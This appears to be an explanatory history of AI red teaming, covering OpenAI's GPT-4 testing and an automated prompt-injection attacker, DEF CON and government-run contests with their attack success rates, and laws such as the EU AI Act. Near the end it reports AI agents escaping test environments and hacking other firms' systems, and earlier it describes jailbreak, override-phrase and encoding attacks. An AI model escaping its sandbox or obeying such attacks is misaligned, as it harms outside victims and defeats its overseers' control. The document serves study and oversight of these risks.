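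The experts could recognise dangers that Anthropic's crowdworkers might have missed. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, got GPT-4 to propose a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. With added tools, such as access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found somewhere to make it. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet.

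OpenAI added the red team's prompts to the model's training data, along with prompts from users, public data sets and language models. A version of GPT-4 graded the new model's replies against written rules, and training rewarded the new model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. This process repeated the 2022 cycle on a commercial scale, with a language model doing part of the scoring.

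By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a standard set of test prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Red teaming does not explain all of this improvement, because OpenAI had also filtered the training data and drawn on its experience with earlier models. Lauren Kahn, who examined military cyberattacks, and others who tested security told Murgia that the replies became considerably safer over the months. But Roya Pakzad, who tested in English and Farsi, still found stereotypes about marginalised groups in the later versions, and more invented names and events in Farsi than in English.

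OpenAI described the trained model as "still quite brittle" and conceded that its methods had not solved jailbreaks. It also acknowledged a bias in its choice of testers. Most had advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the only African tester was Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi. The company expected this selection to favour the risks that already worried academics and AI firms.

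OpenAI took the card's definition of red teaming from the 2020 report by Brundage and his co-authors. In a footnote, it acknowledged that much of the work was really a search for unusual cases in which the model failed, and that it was looking for clearer terms to avoid "false assurances". The testers could inform the launch decision, but OpenAI made it. The company had separately asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race among AI developers, and they predicted that delaying it another six months would reduce that risk. OpenAI released the model in March.

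### What the practice has become

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for a later model, lists many red teamers by name. By the end of that year, OpenAI had a standard procedure, which Ahmad and colleagues, all at the company, described. Staff first decide which risks to test and what kinds of people to invite. They then choose a version of the model, give the testers access and instructions, and specify how to record the results. Testing an early version shows what the model can do without safeguards, but the results may be out of date by launch. Testing the released product is the most realistic, but the public is already using it by then.

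After the campaign, staff decide which recorded examples break company policy and whether the policy needs to change. They then turn selected findings into automated tests that the company can repeat with little effort. For DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on the testers' prompts and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused them or rewrote them safely. OpenAI also created a test after GPT-4o testers noticed that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

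Ahmad and her co-authors say that outside testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. The benefit is limited, since OpenAI selects the testers, sets the scope and decides what counts as a violation. Ahmad and her co-authors also want outsiders to set thresholds for acceptable risk and ways to hold developers to account. They warn that testers may suffer from reading disturbing material, gain an unfair head start in research or business, or discover methods that help criminals. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

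Automated testing has since been done on a much larger scale than in the DeepMind experiment. For *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a major product. The attacker's main task is prompt injection, hiding instructions in material such as an email or web page that an AI system will read while working for someone else. The attacker and its target learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when the target obeys the hidden instructions, and the target earns one for resisting them and finishing its original job. In early trials with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, as the DeepMind tester had in 2022, so OpenAI trained it against many targets with different weaknesses.

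On scenarios from a 2025 competition, this attacker succeeded more often than the human contestants had, though its creators say people may still think of kinds of attack that it would not produce. OpenAI then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6. The model's results vary as widely between tests as those of the invented chatbot. GPT-5.6 withstood all the human attacks from the competition, and the automated attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts in the same scenarios. On sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the training, some of them chosen because they had worked so well before, the model resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks. The 4% figure also has the same weakness as Anthropic's 2022 experiment, because the attacker used to test the model's defences had helped to train them.

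The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, shows the cycle as routine engineering. OpenAI reports an ongoing programme in which staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks and the company fixes them. It retests every known jailbreak from earlier periods in case an old fault has returned, and runs new rounds with its latest automated attackers. People still supply some of the hardest cases, and OpenAI compares models on difficult requests from human red teamers and from real use. By these tests, GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

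## Public exercises at DEF CON and after, 2022 to 2025

While OpenAI's outside experts tested GPT-4 in private, a group of hackers was planning an event where the public could attack language models. They cancelled the event, the Generative Red Team, in January 2023, but held it that August at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers called it the largest public red-team event yet.

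### From a demonstration to the White House

Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village and wrote its recap of the event, traces the idea to DEF CON in August 2022. He had set up two text-to-image programs and was showing visitors how to break them. He displayed 1,000 generated images of "surgeons" beside 1,000 of "nurses" to demonstrate the programs' bias. When Rachel See repeated the demonstration with the words "good nurses", one program produced indecent pictures. Cattell considered this the biggest risk of such systems, because a child could type the same innocent words. Two experienced red teamers, including OpenAI's first, agreed that DEF CON's visitors could test these programs more broadly than a company could.

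Cattell also wanted recruits, since few people who understood hacking also understood machine learning. He took advice from Beau Woods, whose medical-device lab at DEF CON had persuaded another wary industry to let hackers examine its products. Anthropic's experiment with crowdworkers, published at the end of August, gave the organisers a precedent to show people. They later switched from images to text, partly because disturbing images upset people more than disturbing text. The plan involved deliberately producing hate speech on site, which would break DEF CON's code of conduct, so the convention told them to find some companies first.

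A few developers were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Users immediately began publishing ways around its safeguards without warning the company, and did the same with other developers' models. Red teamers inside the companies still understood what the AI Village wanted, but lawyers and communications staff saw it as another group trying to embarrass the companies. No company remained interested, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had given up.

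Cattell then met Austin Carson at Hackers on the Hill. Carson had founded SeedAI, a non-profit group that campaigns for wider access to AI. According to the programme entry for DEF CON's *Hack the Future*, he had been legislative director for the congressman Michael McCaul and had set up the Washington office of the chip maker NVIDIA. Carson promised to make the event happen. In March he held a trial at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where 30 students from Houston Community College attacked an open-source model. A software fault prevented any grading, but the students enjoyed themselves. Cattell met McCaul there, as well as an official from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

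The office liked the event because it fitted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the office's five principles for protecting the public. A company's red team could join a hackers' contest on its own authority, but an event that the White House was going to announce needed approval at the company's highest level. At the end of March, no developer had firmly committed. By 4 May, when the White House announced the event, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to provide models. Microsoft joined as a partner, Scale AI supplied the testing platform, and Cohere and Meta signed up later. The hackers who came up with the event had failed to get the companies to take part without official backing, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the event, credits the White House with convincing them.

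### The rules

The organisers ran the event as a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition in which players score points by completing tasks. Each player had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops. A task might be to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number or describe an invented mountain range as real. The organisers concealed the models' names from players. A player who got the desired result submitted the conversation with an explanation, and graders accepted or rejected the submission. Harder tasks earned more points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

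Cattell puts the number of tasks at 20, but the organisers' press releases give 21. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 by name, and the conversations recorded for those tasks add up to the published total, so 21 is correct. The slides also match each task to principles in the AI Bill of Rights. They cover four of the five principles, omitting the right to turn to a human instead of an automated system, which can't be tested by talking to a chatbot.

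Grading was difficult from the start. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, the organisers needed about one grader for every five players. Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and concluded that final grades needed more than one judge. At DEF CON, one task was to make a model rate some group of people as less valuable than others. A player got a model to say that doctors were worth more than other professions, and the experts could not agree on whether the model had failed. Some thought it was describing a profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the task design, disagreed because who gets to be a doctor is not random.

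The companies also obtained a delay in disclosure. Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*, a press release from the organisers, sets out the terms for researchers who wanted the data early. They could not publish before 10 February 2024, and had to show their papers to the event's stakeholders a month earlier and delete the data afterwards. The organisers promised everyone else the full data set in August 2024. Software companies get similar time to repair security flaws, but this arrangement also let the AI companies see critical research before the public did.

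### What 2,244 people found

In two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The participants included 220 students SeedAI had brought from 18 states. The true number of participants may be slightly lower, because players could return for another session and the organisers had said they would not link visits.

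Players submitted 6,384 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702. That is 42.3% of submissions, although the organisers' slides give 45.39%. It is 15.5% of all conversations, including those players did not submit, which is the figure in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024).

The April 2024 public report gave success rates for individual tasks, and ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* reproduced them. The table adds conversation counts from the slides.

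| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Give the player control of a company network | 1,378 | More than half |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
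| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These rates depend on how players and graders judged the conversations as well as on the models' resistance. Players submitted only conversations they thought had succeeded, and it is easier to recognise a wrong sum than a response that excuses child marriage. A rate of 20% may mean that models rarely excused such abuses, or that players and graders often disagreed about what counts as excusing them.

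Persisting with a conversation does not seem to have helped much. Cattell reports an average of 10.29 turns overall and 8.68 for accepted submissions. He gives no average for rejected submissions but says they were longer in 15 of the tasks, and that the exceptions were more subjective tasks. The slides give an overall average of 9.40 messages, counting each question and each reply separately. Some of the best submissions took a single turn. Cattell recommends that future organisers limit turns in easier tasks, so that players try many approaches instead of persisting with one.

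Well-known tricks did badly. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Prompts that began "You are a", which usually gave the model a role to play, succeeded in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts. Questions containing a false assumption worked better. When a player asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot discussed the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. In DeepMind's automated tests in 2022, innocent questions had similarly drawn many of the offensive replies.

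### What the companies learned, and what the public could not

The event could not show which company's model was safest. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the final report's explanation that the conversations carried no company labels and the systems were not equivalent. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with extra filters. The overall rate of 15.5% is therefore an average across a mix of systems that no customer would use. CyberScoop reported during the event that comparisons between companies would probably be off limits, and Cattell told its reporter that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

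A contest also could not show how often ordinary users meet these faults, because the players were trying to cause them. It was better at uncovering faults that a company's own staff might not look for. Carlos Moreno, who runs an arts and culture group in Tulsa, asked about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering account that left out his part in passing racist laws. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from Germany, found that models stated false information more confidently in German than in English. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that a company cannot test on this scale internally. Singh and colleagues also see public red teaming as a way to make people more aware of how these systems fail, which does not require accurate success rates.

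There is much less evidence of what the companies did next. Alan Mislove, an assistant director at the White House science office, wrote after the event that the organisers would give the developers the data so they could improve their models. He linked it to the companies' promise that summer to allow outside testing. The final report appeared in April 2024, two months late. Its five authors came from Humane Intelligence (Chowdhury's non-profit group), the AI Village, Google and Cohere, and all the partners saw it before publication. Neither Cattell's recap nor the press coverage of the report identifies any fault that a company fixed because of the contest. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* calls for the same information about a later contest that OpenAI ran itself.

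### The second contest at DEF CON

The AI Village changed the task for Generative Red Team 2, in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event with one target, OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, filtered harmful requests and replies. The organisers published a model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately included excessive claims in it. Players had to show that one of those claims was false.

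One bad reply was therefore not enough. A card's claim that a model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests allows for up to five harmful answers in a hundred. Suppose a player makes 200 such requests and gets 20 harmful answers. At the claimed rate, the expected number is at most ten, and the chance of getting 20 or more is below 1%, so the claim is probably false. McGregor and colleagues call a systematic failure of this kind a flaw, as distinct from a single successful attack. The platform logged every prompt and reply, so players could not hide failed attempts.

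Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had demonstrated a known weakness with only one example. To keep people engaged, the judges introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then submitted a large number of jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they excluded jailbreaks from the $50 payments. He then learned to build a proper case and left with $2,350.

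Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for best single submission. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls realising that the contest was about attacking the model card, not the model. He posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarise legislation he had made up, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it did. The judges wanted more than his original eight prompts, so he wrote 12 others and recorded how often each succeeded. The institute then added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

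This public exercise led to a documented but modest change. The institute amended the document but did not change the model, and another of its pages, which the players had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes harm much less likely among responsible users, but that is true only of users who read model cards. The many reports of successful jailbreaks are also hard to interpret, because WildGuard was connected to OLMo more loosely than the organisers realised. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse instead of blocking the answer, so players were partly testing that arrangement.

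CSET (2024) judged the second contest less flashy but more rigorous than the first. The rigour was possible partly because only one developer was involved, and it wanted the reports and had staff at the judges' table.

### The national pilot with NIST

In September and October 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, tried red teaming as part of a larger experiment called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online exercise, and 457 people enrolled. Humane Intelligence organised the exercise, and players attacked three language models, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) counts seven applications from five organisations, probably because it covers the whole experiment and not just the public exercise.

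NIST used harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones. Players tried to get a television guide to reveal plot spoilers, which stood for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner recommend food that a user could not eat, and a travel assistant invent landmarks or routes. This let members of the public practise without producing anything harmful. However, a developer may train a model much harder to protect weapons information than plot spoilers, so results from one do not necessarily carry over to the other. NIST also counted it as a failure when an application withheld information that it should have given, so a chatbot could not score well by refusing everything.

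The pilot compared three tests of the same applications: red teaming, a fixed list of prompts, and ordinary use by volunteers. NIST (2025) published three example results, scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

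NIST warns against comparing one application with another. Within each row, though, red teaming produced the worst score only for the travel assistant. The television guide scored worse with ordinary users than with attackers, and the meal planner scored worst on the fixed list. Three examples are weak evidence, but they count against assuming that red teaming is the strictest test. The judges had trouble rating even these harmless subjects. Across all three kinds of test, they initially recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and could not tell in another 111.

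Organisers picked players for a follow-up exercise from the 30 highest scorers. It took place that October at a security conference in Virginia, where two teams attacked products from four companies and assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for red teaming. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the teams found 139 new ways around the safeguards and considered some of NIST's categories too vague to use. The government never published the full report. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, while NIST declined to comment. Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise publicly in 2025, but they referred to their partner only as an undisclosed part of the US government.

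### Singapore's multilingual challenge

Humane Intelligence took the format to Asia in November and December 2024 with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. Participants looked for biased stereotypes in English and in regional languages. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 350 participants from nine countries. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* gives "more than 50", which may cover only those who attended in person, since others took part online. The organisers identified the four models as Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION.

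The organisers let the testers help define harm. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that, in workshops before the contest, red teamers from each country chose that country's three main concerns about bias. The agency also recommended consulting people in each country on where to set the threshold for a harmful reply. This addressed the problem Cattell had met at Howard University, where one grader could not judge everybody's submissions. Singapore published the results in February 2025, and Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the models gave culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages.

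A second challenge, in January 2026, tested for leaks of confidential data instead of bias. More than 80 invited experts from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden phrase from each of seven simulated applications, once in English and once in a regional language. Scoring required no judgement about harm, because a player either found the phrase or did not. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four types. Attacks that disguised a request with unusual characters or encodings succeeded 52.54% of the time in regional languages and 21.59% in English. But attacks that relied on authority or social convention succeeded more often in English (37.56%) than in regional languages (26.26%). The testers may have been less inventive in English than in their own language, which could explain some of the difference.

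### Who took part and who received the results

| Exercise | Testers | Target | Who received the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 convention visitors and sponsored students | Models from eight developers, names concealed | The companies and approved researchers, then the public |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 convention visitors | One open model and its filter | The developer during the event, then the public |
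| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 US residents, online | Television, meal and travel chatbots | NIST, which published a report a year later |
| Virginia follow-up, 2024 | High scorers from the NIST pilot | Products from four companies | Organisers and government; full report unpublished |
| Singapore, 2024 | Over 350 people from nine countries | Four named models | The Singapore government, then the public |

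Wide participation did not guarantee public access to the findings. Anyone in the United States could try to qualify for the Virginia exercise, but the public never saw its full report. The 2024 DEF CON contest had a far narrower target than the first one, but the developer published the model card both before and after the contest, so anyone can check what changed.

Later contests drew many more attacks but still kept the companies anonymous. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge with Britain's AI Security Institute, offering $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents misbehave, about 100 times the number of conversations at DEF CON in 2023. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers concealed the names of the 22 models while the contest ran.

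## Red teaming is written into government texts, from 2023

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after announcing the DEF CON contest, the White House published promises from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first was to red-team their new models. Over the next three years, red teaming appeared in an American executive order, an international code, official guides in the United States and Japan, and the code that explains how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. These texts often use similar wording, but they differ greatly in who has to test, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result.

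### The companies' promise

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to use both their own staff and independent experts, and to concentrate on five subjects: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; help with finding and exploiting software flaws; the effects of connecting a model to tools or physical equipment; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. OpenAI's testers had already examined most of these in GPT-4, so for at least one company the promise largely described existing practice.

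The promise covered only models more powerful overall than every model already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. It therefore exempted every product the companies were then selling, as well as any later model that only matched a rival's.

For each major new model within that scope, a company would publish a report, including the results of the adversarial tests it had used to judge whether the model was fit for release. It could leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The text did not set a level of danger at which a company had to delay a release, or appoint anyone to check the reports.

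The companies acknowledged that red teaming was "an open area of scientific inquiry". They also promised bounties or prizes to outsiders who found weaknesses, because some might remain "even after robust red-teaming". They accepted that red teaming was essential for building successful products, maintaining public confidence and guarding against threats to national security. It is unclear from the text which of these reasons mattered most to the people who negotiated it.

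The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Biden administration called them a first step towards binding obligations.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model whose underlying abilities met the definition was covered even if it had safeguards. Biden relied on the authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

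Companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the finished model against theft, and their red-team results. NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any red teaming it had conducted on four subjects: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had conducted no such tests had no results to report, so it is doubtful whether the order required companies to test.

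The reporting clause required companies to report the results to the federal government, but it did not require anyone to publish them. After a bad result, a company had to describe what it had done to meet its safety objectives. The clause gave officials no power to stop a release.

Because nobody can know how dangerous a model is before testing it, the order used computing power as a provisional threshold. The reporting duty applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the number of operations, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, D:

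C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations, just above the order's threshold of 10²⁶. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A company can calculate this figure before training begins. But it measures computation rather than danger, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. The order told the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions properly and keep them up to date.

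Biden's order also gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines to help developers run red-team tests, and a companion for generative AI to its existing advice on managing AI risks. NIST was also to help provide places to run the tests. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The White House budget office had to give agencies recommendations on outside testing of the AI they used, including red teaming of generative AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His own order on model testing relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

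### Where the official definition came from

The order defined AI red teaming for the whole federal government. Much of its definition matches one in a 2020 report by Brundage, who worked at OpenAI, and colleagues. Bold type marks the shared words.

| Part of the definition | 2020 report | 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "a **structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities**" | "a **structured** testing **effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities**" |
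| Target | "a plan, organization, or technical **system**" | "an AI **system**" |
| Setting | None given | "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI" |
| Testers | "**often performed by dedicated 'red teams'**" | "most **often performed by dedicated 'red teams'**" |
| Method | "seek to **adopt** an attacker's mindset and **methods**" | "**adopt** adversarial **methods**" |
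| Examples of flaws | None given | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, risks of misuse |

Two definitions of the same activity might share words such as "structured" or "vulnerabilities" by chance, but two such long matching phrases are unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone borrowed the wording. The match does not show who proposed it for the order. OpenAI had used the 2020 definition in its *GPT-4 System Card* seven months earlier, so a drafter could have found it there, in the original report, or in a later document that copied either one. A company could also have suggested it. Even if OpenAI supplied the definition, that would not show that it wanted the reporting duty attached to it.

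The new definition drops the attacker and adds biased output, which the 2020 report had treated under bounties. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the definition was broader than the usual one in computer security, because the testing does not have to concern security or use adversarial methods. It also mentions collaboration with developers but not independence from them, which the Defense Science Board had considered essential to a red team. A company's own staff could therefore meet the definition by looking for ordinary errors in their product.

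The definition was also broader than the order's reporting duty. It counted discriminatory output as a flaw that red teams might find, but bias was not among the four subjects companies had to report on until NIST's guidance appeared. The voluntary commitments had included bias.

In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues quoted the order's definition of red teaming when they introduced OpenAI's methods. They added that NIST's work on testing guidelines drew partly on methods that OpenAI and other developers had already worked out. The companies were thus helping to shape the standard by which the government would judge their reports.

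### International codes and official guides

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the day Biden signed the order. Its first recommendation is that developers find and reduce risks before and after release, using both their own tests and independent outside ones, with red teaming given as an example. It also recommends that developers publish the results of red teaming they used to decide whether a model was ready to leave development. The July commitments had included nearly the same promise about adversarial testing. The G7 code has no penalties, and developers choose their own tests.

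Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In preparation, the UK government published a paper recommending nine processes for companies' safety policies, the second of which was "Model Evaluations and Red Teaming". According to the paper, many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine in Washington in July. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the European Union gave developers of frontier models a particular responsibility for safety testing, but created no means of enforcing it.

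NIST published its generative AI profile on 26 July 2024, exactly 270 days after the order. The profile identifies 12 risks and suggests actions organisations can take against them. It divides red teams into members of the public, experts, a mix of the two, and people working with AI. These categories matched what DEF CON's organisers and OpenAI were already doing. NIST cautioned that the quality of the results depends on the testers' backgrounds and expertise, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. Like the rest of NIST's framework, the profile is voluntary.

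Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, followed in September 2024 with a guide to red teaming. It is for organisations that develop or provide AI systems, especially those built on language models, but it does not require them to test. The guide defines red teaming as testing from an attacker's point of view, which is closer to the older security meaning than Biden's definition was. It covers planning the exercise, carrying out the attacks, and reporting the results with a plan for improvement, and it recommends testing both before and after release. The findings go to the organisation's own managers, who decide what to fix.

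### The European duty to test

The European Union made adversarial testing a legal obligation. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Developers must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's explanatory *Recital 114* calls for the evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market.

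The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

Article 55 requires adversarial testing, of which red teaming is the best-known form, but does not use the term "red teaming". Developers may show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European technical standard. Otherwise they must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Independent experts prepared the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and its safety chapter lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" among several ways to evaluate a model.

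The Code is much more detailed than the American texts. Every company that signs must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights. Testers must try at least as hard as the criminals they are worried about would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. They must also check whether safeguards survive jailbreaks and further training designed to remove them.

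Evaluators should have both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, for example a doctorate or three years' relevant work. They need access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

The company must also bring in outside evaluators who are financially independent of it and not under its control. It is exempt if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier model that counts as safe. It is also exempt if it searches early but cannot find anyone qualified, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Companies might use the second exemption often, since few people can test the most advanced models.

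After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 working days, much less than the delay at DEF CON in 2023.

Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each, chosen at random so that the company can't send only its most reassuring examples. The company must also explain in the report why the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the outside evaluators influenced the decision to release the model. The office keeps trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential.

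If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The sponsor of the FAA's red team had no such duty to act. The weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them to the AI Office.

The Code also uses "red-teaming" in its older sense, in a separate passage on protecting unreleased models from theft. There it means trying to get past a company's network security and into its buildings, much as the NSA's team attacked government networks in 1997.

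### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or taken off the market. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

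Under the law, the AI Office can first ask for documents. If these are not enough, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then negotiate, and the European Commission can make a company's offer to reduce a risk legally binding. The Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions, which it had already been holding with developers for a year, and to use its formal powers if those fail.

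Christoph doubts that the office has enough staff for this work and notes that very few independent people can evaluate the most advanced models. He also describes an incentive to sign the Code, since companies that have not signed, notably Meta, can expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it.

The first test of these powers arose from accidents during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the Commission's interest in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,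 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and that some argue its research exemption excludes such testing. Under the Code, by contrast, companies should manage systemic risks throughout development, including before a model goes on the market. If the lawyers' argument succeeds, the Commission may be able to fine a company for testing too little before release but not for damage that the tests cause.

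### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the provisional threshold in Biden's since-revoked order. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments, the results, and how outside assessors were involved. The law lets companies choose their tests, but the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises red teaming there has to carry it out.

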